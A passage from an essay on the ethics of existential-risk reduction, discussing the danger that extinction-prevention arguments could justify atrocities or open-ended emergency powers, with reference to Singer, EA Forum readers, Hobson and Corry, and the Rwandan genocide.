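Torres fears the opposite danger, that people will commit atrocities to prevent an existential catastrophe. If 10¹⁶ future lives count, even a version of Project B that killed 5 million people would save almost a billion on average. Bostrom doesn't recommend anything like this. But in *The Hinge of History*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2021) points out that Marx never expected a government acting in his name to terrorise its people either, and that the Nazis justified mass murder by promising a "Thousand-Year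 Reich". Singer recommends reducing the risk of extinction by means that also help people now, such as education and the relief of poverty.

EA Forum readers discussing Singer's essay replied that people can abuse any view that ranks some problems above others. They also doubted that relieving poverty reduces existential risk as effectively as work aimed directly at it. Both points seem right. One reader added that rich countries' failure to intervene in Rwanda was itself an atrocity, so a rule against committing atrocities isn't enough. Another suggested a duty to prevent atrocities, limited by an absolute ban on committing one to prevent a worse one. That would rule out the murderous version of Project B and still leave a reason to pay for Project A.

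Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are more worried about governments. They are responding to Sears (2020), who proposed in *Existential Security* making humanity's survival the central aim of security policy. Sears relied on the Copenhagen School's idea that a threat to something's existence can justify exceptional measures. Hobson and Corry think justifying exceptional measures this way becomes more dangerous when the aim is to protect humanity from risks.

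A threat is usually a particular enemy or event, so the emergency can end when it has passed. Measures against a risk may never end, because a risk is only a possibility of harm and some possibility always remains. Someone also has to decide what humanity needs, and Hobson and Corry expect the most powerful states to do this and to present their own interests as everyone's. They point out that people have often used violence in the name of humanity and civilisation.

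Governments may still be justified in taking exceptional measures in some cases. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, few people would object to suspending some ordinary rules to deflect it. But the evidence should be public, and the powers should be no wider than the danger requires and lapse unless lawmakers vote to renew them. Forethought suggests a similar renewal clause for major treaties, so that hasty decisions do not bind people forever.

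An inclusive definition would not remove this danger and might spread it. In 1994 the organisers of the Rwandan genocide told Hutus that the Tutsis were planning to enslave or exterminate them. The claim was false, but it was about the survival of a people, which an inclusive definition would count as existential.
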